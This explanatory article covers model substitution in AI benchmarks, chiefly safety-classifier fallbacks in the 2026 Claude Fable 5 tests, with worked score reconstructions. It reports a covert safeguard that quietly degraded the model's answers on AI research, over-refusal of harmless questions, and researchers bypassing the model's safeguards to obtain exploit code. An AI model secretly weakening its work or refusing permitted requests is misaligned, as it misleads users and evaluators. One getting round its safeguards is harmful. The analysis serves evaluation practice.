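# Undisclosed model substitution in AI benchmark runs, and how far benchmarks run by the vendor can be trusted

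## What a benchmark score measures, and who runs the test

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Researchers and buyers use the scores to compare models, and companies include them in nearly every release announcement. Some benchmarks have influenced the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech-to-text test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped cause a long slump in AI funding, and the ImageNet image-recognition test set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

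Model substitution means that some of the answers behind a benchmark score came from a different model or version than the one named. In June 2026 a second model answered part of the independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and in April 2025 Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard. Some substitutions are hidden, others are disclosed in the documentation but not in the published result, and a few are disclosed beside the score. These are not the same offence, though people often treat them as if they were.

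### One run, step by step

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, describes in its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, how it runs Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The run starts from 66 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security, each with its own automatic tests.

The harness, here mini-swe-agent, is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. It sends the model a task, the model replies with a command, and the harness executes the command in an isolated environment and sends back the output. This continues for at most 500 steps. Each step is a request over the network to an endpoint, the address through which a company hosts a model. The request contains the name of the model the tester wants and the transcript so far. The response is text, usually with a field naming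 a model. The tester never sees the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

After the model finishes a task, a separate container runs the tests, and the model fails the task if any test fails. Artificial Analysis runs the whole set three times, for a total of 198 attempts and up to 99,000 requests, and publishes the average pass rate. The difference between passing and failing one task in all three rounds is 1.5 points in the score.

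Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can also affect the score. Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents by the company Surge AI, but it uses a different grading model from Surge AI and feeds in the documents differently. It warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's.

Benchmark scores can vary a good deal even when the same model answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines the sources of this variation. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, different prompts and temperatures (the setting for randomness) gave averages between 74% and 80% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, though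 chance could explain that spread on a test of only 198 questions. A substitution that lowers a score by two or three points would be hard to distinguish from differences of this size, so a disagreement between two scores is not enough to reveal one.

### Where another model can enter

A vendor, the company that makes or sells a model, may give a tester a private endpoint before launch. That endpoint may serve a special snapshot, a fixed version of the weights that customers will never get. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, acknowledged this possibility in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview. Artificial Analysis responds by repeating its tests from accounts that the vendor cannot recognise. A difference between the tested and the sold version can also be public knowledge. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes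 that its tests used the public product, which Google called a "variation" of the model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The model name in the request can be an alias, a label that the vendor can point to a new version. In OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the alias gpt-5.6 points to the model gpt-5.6-sol, and chat-latest points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest in June, August and October 2026, so a June score for chat-latest is for a model that the name no longer refers to.

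A router, a service that decides where each request goes, may also sit between the tester and the model. OpenRouter's *Reliability & Automatic Failover* explains that the company's router by default tries another host of the same model when one host fails. The model's name stays the same, but the new host may serve a compressed copy, with weights stored at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. If the customer has listed alternative models, the router can also switch to a different model. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* says this happens when the preferred model is down, is over its rate limit, or refuses a request on moderation grounds. A switch caused by lack of capacity is a capacity fallback.

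Some vendors screen requests with a safety classifier, a separate AI system placed in front of the model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when the classifier declines a request to one of the company's recent models, the customer normally receives a refusal. A customer who has switched on fallbacks receives an answer from another Claude model, and the response includes that model's name. An overloaded server does not trigger this safety fallback.

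After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One declined step in the middle of a long benchmark task can therefore mean that the fallback model handles every later step. If the classifier intervenes while a reply is streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial answer, so the reply contains text from both models.

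Substitution can raise or lower a score, depending on the comparison. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a classifier blocks the named model on ten. The model solves 60 of the other 90 and would have solved seven of the blocked ten, so it would have scored 67 without the classifier. A weaker fallback model solves four of the ten. If the runner credits those four to the named model, the blended score is 64. If every blocked task counts as a failure, the strict score is 60. The blended score is therefore four points higher than what the named model achieved with the classifier and three points lower than what it would have achieved without it.

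A vendor may substitute a model deliberately, by preparing a special version for a leaderboard. The model can also change without anyone planning it, for example when an alias starts pointing to another version partway through a test, or when a router redirects requests away from a busy host.

### Builder, runner, vendor, funder

Four roles matter in judging a score: the builder writes the tasks and scoring rules, the runner carries out the test, the vendor supplies the model, and the funder pays. In the Terminal-Bench example, the builders are researchers at Stanford University, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors, and the runner is Artificial Analysis. One organisation can fill several roles, and the funder is not always easy to identify. Artificial Analysis's founders told Latent Space that it takes no payment for a place on its public rankings, but it does sell private benchmarking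 to AI companies. When Epoch AI compared hosts of open models on OpenRouter's platform, OpenRouter sponsored the credits for the experiments. Epoch AI disclosed this and said that it kept full editorial control. Neither tie shows bias, but a reader would want to know about both.

Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology document for its model Gemini 3.5 Flash, covers scores that came from different parties but look alike in the finished table. Google ran the public test Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself. The builders of Toolathlon, another benchmark, ran theirs and supplied the results. For ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test with a partly secret question set, Google took the score from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. For GDPval-AA, a version of an OpenAI benchmark for office work, it used figures from Artificial Analysis, a third party.

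A vendor can also run a test whose questions are not public. The benchmark's builder keeps the questions off the internet so that they do not leak into training data, but then has to let the vendor see them. Google DeepMind (2026) described the traditional choice as a trade-off in which either the evaluators hand over their prompts or the vendor hands over its weights. A builder can limit the exposure by never giving the vendor some of the questions, called a holdout set, and can later use them to check the result.

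### Why the vendor usually goes first

Before launch, only the vendor can test a model, unless it gives someone else access through a private endpoint. Outsiders who wait for the release have to test when hosting is least reliable and demand for scores is highest. Epoch AI found that outside hosts served a newer open model noticeably worse than an established one, with cut-off answers and rate-limit errors. Testing is also expensive. George Cameron, the other founder of Artificial Analysis, told Latent Space that the company's testing costs had grown much faster than linearly, partly because a reliable average needs many repeats.

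So there is little outside evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, often a leaderboard rather than the vendor. Scores from the vendor alone were most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%), where a model works through many steps with tools, and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). *The novelty exposed* (2026) surveyed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

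The vendor that runs the test controls the settings, including how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. In a 2025 table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google noted that the higher of two scores for xAI's Grok models came from majority voting, in which the model answers 64 times and the most frequent answer counts. The vendor also controls the harness. Google ran SWE-Bench Pro on Gemini 3.5 Flash with an internal version of its own harness, which outsiders cannot simply download and rerun. The vendor also chooses which of its own and its rivals' results to publish.

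In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026), Benjamin Marie, who writes a newsletter on language models, compared four launch tables from one week of September 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its model Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic and Google both reported 75.4% for Opus 5, and Meta reported 68.3%. Google had copied its figure from Anthropic, so the match doesn't corroborate Anthropic's score. Marie attributes gaps this large to differences in benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, which seems right, and the tables contain no evidence of a swapped model.

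Some evidence also favours the vendors. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs, and found that most agreed closely and systematic over-estimation was rare. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, which leaves far less room for a special harness than the agentic benchmarks that now come first in launch tables. The result is therefore reassuring about simple tests but can't be generalised much beyond them.

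### Degrees of disclosure

If whoever runs a benchmark knows that a second model answered some of the tasks, they can disclose this in the score's label, for instance by naming both models in the chart. They can also use a footnote under the chart, which is a little easier to miss, or, further from the score, a technical document such as a methodology page or the long report that vendors publish with a new model. Google used a document of this kind to state that its results came from the public Gemini API, under the model ID gemini-3.5-flash.

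UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, a widely used harness maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps a log of which model served each answer and how many fallbacks occurred in each task. Anyone with the log can work out the fallback rate, the share of tasks in which the fallback model produced some or all of the answer. A table that gives only the final percentage omits this information. Even when there is no fallback, the log is useful for telling refusals from failed tasks, since a refusal normally scores zero, as a failure does.

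The last possibility is no disclosure at all, which is the only case where a substitution is fully hidden. A substitution disclosed in a label or footnote appears beside the score. One recorded only in a technical document or log can still be found, but not from the result itself. A general help page about how fallbacks work is not enough to establish whether a fallback model was used in a particular test.

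### A set of weights, or a service

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes a model from an endpoint, which is a hosted instance of the model. One model can have many endpoints at different companies. Customers pay for the endpoint and everything around it, including classifiers, routers, rate limits and bugs. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had degraded two of its GPT-6 models. It did not change the models' names, but it advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

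Outsiders can measure the gap between the two, at least for models whose weights are public. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes how the company runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, tests commercial endpoints with the same questions, and reports each endpoint's accuracy as a percentage of the reference accuracy. Outsiders can't build this reference for a closed model because they don't have its weights.

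Even a careful evaluator may score the same technical error in two ways. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it marked answers wrong if they still failed with a technical error after several retries, a convention it thought suitable for evaluating hosts. For its regular benchmark results on models, it resolves such errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. Both conventions are sensible, but they would produce different scores for the same model on the same day.

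Each documented case of substitution therefore raises the question of whether the score was a claim about a set of weights or about the service a customer receives. In the invented benchmark above, the weights score 67. The service scores 64 for a customer who has switched on the fallback and 60 for one who has left it off. All three scores are legitimate, but a reader who sees one beside the model's name, with no fallback rate, cannot tell which it is.

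## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: independent tests in which a second model answered

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers in front of it, while Mythos 5 was limited to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies and had some safeguards lifted. Outside organisations soon published scores for Fable 5 and reported that a weaker, cheaper model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered some of the questions in several of their tests. They differed in how they counted those answers, and on one science test the choice of method moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

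### How the fallback worked

According to Anthropic's launch post, the classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity work in general, from reconnaissance to writing exploits. They also cover most biology and chemistry requests, because Anthropic was no longer certain that its older, narrower block on bioweapons questions was enough. They are also meant to detect distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5. Anthropic said it would inform users each time. It also said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, which meant they would flag some harmless requests, and that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback to Opus 4.8.

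That 5% figure is an average over customers' sessions, and the average session has little in common with a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, so nobody could have used the figure to predict the fallback rate on a particular test.

Anthropic published two different results for Fable 5 on cyber tasks. In the system card, its technical report on the model, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks because Opus 4.8 ends up doing them. For a chart in the launch post, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests without falling back to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress. Both results are accurate. The system card describes what a user with the fallback gets, and the chart is evidence that the classifiers catch this kind of request.

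*How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, an article by the AI news outlet Machine Heart that circulates in a condensed English version, reports that the system card also described a filter for frontier AI research, such as work on training pipelines, that made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The earlier weaker answers came from Fable 5 itself, so they were not model substitution in the strict sense. But anyone who benchmarked the model on AI research before the change could have measured a degraded version without any sign of it in the results.

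### What a tester could see

Testers saw different things depending on how their requests reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic and the user got a notice. The switch was also automatic in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which some evaluators use as a harness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the text of the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find which tasks Opus 4.8 had worked on. Through the API, the interface that programs use to call the model, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback.

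These differences make some reports hard to interpret. The software security company Endor Labs gave Fable 5 200 coding tasks that involve fixing vulnerabilities, and reported on June 10 that it had seen no safety refusals. But it ran the test in Claude Code, where a flagged request triggers a switch to another model instead of a refusal, so any number of fallbacks could have occurred. Endor Labs also recorded more timeouts than with any earlier combination of model and harness, which it blamed on Fable 5's long thinking. This suggests that Fable 5 itself did much of the work, though only the log events could show how much.

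The API can also mislead testers, because it returns a refusal as an ordinary response with a short code that gives the reason for stopping. In *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board*, a July evaluation by the company Caura.ai, Fable 5 refused even to explain the difference between DNA and RNA. Caura.ai's software logged all 110 calls as successful, although some were refusals. A tester who did not check the code would have marked those blank replies as wrong answers and mistaken them for a weakness of the model.

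### Scores that include the second model's answers

Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis access to Fable 5 before the launch. Artificial Analysis ran the model at maximum reasoning effort with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and named the fallback in the line introducing the results. Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9, about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

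The fallback rate was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's own knowledge test. On GDPval-AA, which consists of office work, Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on only 2% of tasks.

The 64.9 should not be compared with scores from later in the year. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch, reports that Fable 5 with its fallback scored 60 on the same index by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the summer.

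The testing company Vals AI turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8 because it met a high rate of refusals through the API, especially on biology and cybersecurity, according to its results page, *Claude Fable 5* (2026). This mainly affected four tests: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. With the fallback, Fable 5 took first place on the Vals Index, the company's composite of economically useful tasks, with 75.15% (The Batch gives 75.14%), roughly five points above Opus 4.8 alone.

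Vals AI also calculated strict scores, which count every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the composite index then fell by only a quarter of a point, to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, its score fell by almost 38 points, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The index consists largely of work that doesn't trigger the classifiers, so it is a poor guide to what a biologist will experience.

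### A formula for the blended score

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of who did what. Let f be the fallback rate, a the named model's accuracy on the tasks it answered alone, and b the accuracy on the tasks in which the fallback model took part. The blended score is then

S = (1 − f)a + fb.

The strict score keeps only the first part:

T = (1 − f)a.

The difference S − T equals fb, the points that the fallback model contributed. If a tester publishes S, T and f, anyone can work out both accuracies. With only two of the three, the accuracies stay uncertain, but each must be between 0% and 100%, and that alone can narrow the range considerably.

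On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis published a blended score of 53% and a fallback rate of 9%. Fable 5's own accuracy on the unflagged questions was therefore between 48.4%, if Opus 4.8 got every flagged question right, and 58.2%, if it got them all wrong. The strict score is between 44% and 53%. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on the whole test. If it did equally well on the flagged questions, Fable 5 got about 54% of the unflagged questions right, and the strict score would be about 49%.

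The blended score understates Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on the questions Fable 5 answered itself. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions in both runs, so the two scores should be about equal there. Fable 5's overall lead of more than seven points must therefore come almost entirely from the other 91% of the questions, where its lead works out at nearly eight points.

The classifiers remove tasks by subject, so the remaining tasks are not a random sample. In all these calculations, Fable 5's accuracy on those tasks, a, may therefore differ from what it would have achieved on the full test. Also, b is not always the accuracy of Opus 4.8 alone, since Opus 4.8 may take over partway through a task.

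### GPQA Diamond, worked through

On GPQA, Vals AI's blended score is 93.18% and its strict score is 55.56%, but the fallback rate, f, is unknown. If both scores describe the same runs, the fallback model contributed 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points. It must have answered at least that percentage of the questions, so f is at least 37.6%. Fable 5 contributed the other 55.56 points, so it answered at least 55.56% of the questions and f is at most 44.4%.

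Each value of f in this range fixes the two accuracies:

| Fallback rate (f) | Accuracy on questions Fable 5 answered (a) | Accuracy on questions that fell back (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 37.6% | 89.1% | 100% |
| 40.7% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| 44.4% | 100% | 84.7% |

The middle row is the most likely. It assumes that Opus 4.8 did as well on the flagged questions as on GPQA as a whole. From Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, it appears to have scored 92.42% on the whole benchmark by itself. GPQA covers biology, chemistry and physics, so a fallback rate of about 41% is plausible if the classifiers flag most biology and chemistry questions but no physics questions.

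The bounds depend on both scores coming from the same runs. A score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is 184.5 correct answers, so the blended score must be an average of at least two passes through the test. The strict score is exactly 110 out of 198, which could be one pass or an average. If Vals AI took the strict score from a separate run, the bounds would shift a little, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

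The strict score of 55.56% is therefore almost useless as a measure of the model's scientific knowledge. Fable 5 was probably right on about 94% of the questions it answered itself. The strict score does fairly describe what an API customer would receive with the fallback off, and 94th place is about right for that customer. The blended score of 93.18% is so close to Opus 4.8's own score that it gives little evidence of whether Fable 5 was any better. GPQA was nearly solved by then, and neither scoring method could have distinguished between two models that both answer more than 90% of the questions correctly.

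### Separating the tasks by who answered

A tester can also leave out the flagged tasks and examine the rest, as *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) does. The test is built from projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed, such as financial workbooks, machining plans and 3D models. An agent gets a virtual machine with the input files and necessary software, and has up to five hours to produce the finished work. A program then usually compares the result with a reference that the agent cannot see. The pass rate counts only tasks with full marks.

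The team ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, so when a classifier was triggered, Opus 4.8 took over mid-task and only the log showed the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluators found this in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to the 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Overall, it was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 alone.

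These numbers are inconsistent. With f at 35%, the formula gives a blended score of 21.0%, not 22.0%. A score of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks fell back, and rounding is too small to explain the gap.

The likely explanation is that the runs were counted differently for the overall score and for the split. The public set has 152 tasks. Pass rates of 22.8% and 23.8% both give whole numbers of passes only if the group contains 101 tasks, of which Fable 5 passed 23 and GPT-5.5 passed 24. That leaves 51 tasks, or 34% of the set, close to the reported 35%. Nine passes out of 51 is 17.6%, the rate reported for the tasks that fell back. On this count, Fable 5 with its fallback passed 32 of 152 tasks, or 21.1%.

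The official 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes, and half a pass is possible only if the team ran some tasks more than once and averaged the results. Sun and colleagues repeated runs for some configurations, and their main table marks Fable 5 as one of them. So the 22.0% is probably an average over repeated runs, while the split uses one run per task. This is a reconstruction from rounded percentages, but it fits every published figure. It implies that the true fallback rate was about a third, not 15%.

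The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% amounts to fewer than three passes on 51 tasks, and the two groups contain different tasks, which may not be equally hard, so the split doesn't show that the fallback lowered Fable 5's score by five points. Measuring the fallback's effect would require running the model without classifiers on the same 51 tasks. The evidence for Fable 5's rank against GPT-5.5 is a little stronger, since Fable 5 came just behind on both counts, though the gap was a single pass on the tasks it completed alone.

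The paper's main table lists the 22.0% under Claude Code with Fable 5, with no note in the row or caption that Opus 4.8 helped. A reader who saw only the table would take the 22.0% for one model's score, even though the evaluators had separated the two models elsewhere. Newer scores are also not comparable with these, because version 1.1 of the benchmark has 122 tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which helped fund it.

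### A test that the classifiers blocked completely

In *ProgramBench* (2026), a model gets a finished program without its source code and has to rebuild it from scratch by studying its behaviour. The fallback rate on this benchmark was 100%, according to a chart in The Batch. The task isn't an attack, but attackers study software in much the same way. The task instructions also begin with a description of the test as a "reverse-engineering benchmark", at least in the version that *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces. That wording may well have been enough to trigger the cybersecurity classifier.

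With f at 100%, none of Fable 5's own answers count, so the strict score is zero and the blended score is Opus 4.8's score. Anthropic therefore gave a result for Mythos 5, which has the same weights but no classifier. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the launch, lists Mythos 5 at 84% to 93% and Opus 4.8 at 79% to 88%. The public model thus scored about five points lower on this test than the same weights without the classifier.

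Machine Heart nevertheless reported that Fable 5 had come first on ProgramBench after refusing all 200 tasks. The refusals are credible because the other accounts agree on them, but the claim of first place is not. A model that scores zero cannot lead a ranking by score unless every other model also scores zero. With the fallback on, Fable 5 could at best tie with Opus 4.8, apart from random variation between runs. Someone may have put Mythos 5's result under Fable 5's name, which would explain a first place, but the article gives no ranking that would confirm this.

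Vals AI's own announcement supports the more modest version. The company claimed first place for Fable 5 on every coding benchmark "with a scored Fable 5 result", which suggests that it left Fable 5 unscored on at least one. The claim about ProgramBench is not a reliable example of a leaderboard that rewards refusals.

### One model or two?

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, objected that the June rankings compared single models with a pair of models working together. Others replied that these tests compare services, and that Opus 4.8 is part of the service sold as Fable 5.

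The objection is strongest when Fable 5 is compared with another company's model. A model that refuses a question normally gets no marks for it, while Fable 5 got whatever marks Opus 4.8's answer earned. If Opus 4.8 solved somewhat more than half of the 8% of tasks that fell back to it on the Artificial Analysis index, it contributed between four and five points before any weighting, about the size of Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5. But the index combines ten tests with different scoring, and the fallbacks were concentrated in a few of them, so the published figures do not show whether Fable 5 would still have led if those tasks had scored zero.

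Fable 5 with its fallback was at a disadvantage compared with the unrestricted model. Its classifiers passed requests to a generally weaker model based on the subject of the request, whether or not Fable 5 would have solved the task. This differs from a system that tries one model, checks the answer and then tries another, which has a real advantage over a single model.

There are also good reasons for the service argument. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out, a score without classifiers describes a version that the public cannot use. Artificial Analysis applied the same logic when it included the cost of Opus 4.8 in its figure of about $2,200 for Humanity's Last Exam. The argument's weakness is that Fable 5 was more than one service. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both turned the fallback on, so their blended scores did not describe what an API customer with the default settings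 received.

A score that measures the service can also go out of date without any change to the weights, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. After the July re-release, which sent more coding requests to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a coding test by the company Mercor, fell from 65.5% to 54.8%.

ARC Prize did not run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's new rule of keeping all prompts for 30 days would have exposed the private questions. This also avoided the problem of a second model answering.

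Delangue is right about the label, but the blended score is still useful to a customer choosing a product. That customer also needs the fallback rate for their own kind of work. Someone who wants to know which company has the strongest model needs Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself or, better, a score for Mythos 5.

Vals AI had adopted a better format by September. *Claude Fable 5.1* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that the successor model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the fallback and 79.03% with every assisted task counted as a failure, and that 23 of the 267 tasks were assisted. From these figures, readers can calculate without any assumptions that Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the 244 tasks it did alone (86.5%) and 16 of the 23 it did with help from the fallback models (69.6%).

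## Changes behind an unchanged model name

Vals AI could separate the assisted tasks from the rest because each fallback left a trace, but one of Fable 5's safeguards left no trace in the first days after the June launch. Anthropic then changed the classifiers at the start of July without changing the model's name. OpenAI had already rerouted some users of its coding model in February. Two scores recorded under the same model name a few weeks apart could therefore measure different systems.

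### A safeguard that users could not see

One paragraph of the original version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a safeguard that quietly weakened Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development. The safeguard applied to requests for help with tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about language models, reproduced the paragraph on June 10.

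Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike prompt modification, fine-tuning comes close to model substitution, because a model with retrained weights is arguably a different version.

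Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, around 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. They probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but the 0.03% figure does not show how often an AI laboratory would have been affected.

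Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against the developers most willing to ignore the ban. It explained only afterwards why it had hidden the restriction, in a statement that Willison (2026) copied on June 11. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic thought an invisible one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and could ship sooner.

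The reaction was hostile, even among people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the company "anti-science" for secretly degrading a research tool. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected the restrictions to slow science in general, including medical research that relies on AI.

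Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply to any restriction on this work, visible or not, but Anthropic conceded only that the restriction should not have been secret. It apologised, told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its original argument for secrecy. The system card's changelog entry for June 11 records that the earlier safeguard was replaced, but the revised section no longer contains the list of methods or the traffic estimate, which readers now have to find in copies such as Willison's.

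### The effect on a test of AI research skill

A benchmark about training infrastructure or chip design would have consisted largely of requests that the safeguard was built to catch. Suppose such a benchmark has 100 tasks, Fable 5 normally solves 60% of them, and the safeguard catches 40. If the model solves its usual 60% of the other 60 tasks but, when weakened, only 10 of those 40, its score is 36 + 10 = 46%. The tester sees no refusals and no second model in the log, and concludes that Fable 5 is mediocre at AI research.

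With the visible fallback, the same test would be much easier to interpret. If Opus 4.8 solved 18 of the 40 flagged tasks, the blended score would be 54%, and the log would show which 40 tasks it had worked on. The tester could then report that Fable 5 solved 36 of the 60 tasks it did alone. With the covert version, a tester could not separate the two models' results, even after reading about the safeguard in the system card.

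The error would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage on a leaderboard, since rival models on the same test had no such handicap. It matters more for safety research, because an outside group that used Fable 5 to judge how far AI could automate AI research would have reached too low an estimate. Anthropic based its own assessment of that risk on Mythos 5, which did not have these safeguards, so the two would have been measuring different things.

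The practical damage was probably small, because the public was exposed to the covert safeguard for only about three days before Anthropic suspended public access to both models on June 12. Testers with access before the launch may also have encountered it, if Anthropic had already switched it on.

### The July re-release

The suspension followed a US export control order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same, but still trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with this classifier.

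Anthropic warned in advance that the new classifier would send more harmless requests to Opus 4.8 during routine coding and debugging. The announcement described no change to the model itself.

Mercor ran its APEX-SWE benchmark on Fable 5 before the June launch and again in July. The benchmark has two categories: Integration, which means building and connecting systems, and Observability, which means finding faults from the records that running software produces. Mercor reported a score of 65.5% in June (*Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026) and 54.8% in July (*Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*). Opus 4.8 on its own had scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 stayed in first place, but its lead shrank by about half.

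The three overall scores can be used to estimate what share of tasks moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. If the flagged tasks were typical, moving every task would have lowered the score by the difference between the two models' averages, 65.5 − 45.3 = 20.2 points. The score fell by 10.7 points, about 53% of that difference. On this assumption, Opus 4.8 ran roughly half of the tasks that Fable 5 had run in June.

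Mercor published no fallback rate to compare with this, but its category scores provide a partial check. Opus 4.8 was 26 points behind Fable 5 on Observability in June, which puts it at about 44% there. Since the overall scores are simple averages of the two categories, it must have scored about 47% on Integration. The same calculation can then be done for each category:

| APEX-SWE | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Opus 4.8 | Implied share of tasks moved |
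|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | about 47% | 14% |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | about 44% | 74% |
| Overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | 45.3% | 53% |

The category estimates average 44%, which is more accurate than the 53% from the overall calculation. That calculation is too high because it assumes that the fallbacks were spread evenly across categories, when they were concentrated in the one where Fable 5 had its largest lead and each fallback lowered the score most.

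A 74% rate on debugging tasks is possible even if the classifier, which is meant to catch attackers, flags few individual requests. An agent sends many requests during one task, and one flag can switch the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If a task takes 50 requests and each has an independent 2.7% chance of triggering the classifier, about three-quarters of tasks will have at least one flag.

These estimates are rough. Opus 4.8 may do better or worse when it inherits a half-finished task than when it starts from the beginning. The flagged tasks may also have been unusual. If Fable 5 would have solved every one and Opus 4.8 solved none, a fallback rate of only 11% would explain the whole drop. Some of the drop may also be random variation. Mercor gave a margin of 6.2 points on the June score. If the July margin was similar and the runs were independent, the margin on the difference is just under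 nine points, so the overall drop is only slightly larger than chance might produce. The 19-point drop in Observability is more convincing. The two-point drop in Integration could easily be noise, and the true fallback rate there might be zero.

Mercor's second benchmark, APEX-Agents, serves as a control. It covers law, banking and consulting, and Fable 5 scored 43.3% on it in July, against 43.6% for the original release. A change in the weights would probably have affected this score too, so the classifier is the best explanation for the fall in APEX-SWE. Mercor suggested that the re-released model struggled with diagnosis, but it is more likely that Opus 4.8 was doing much of the diagnosis.

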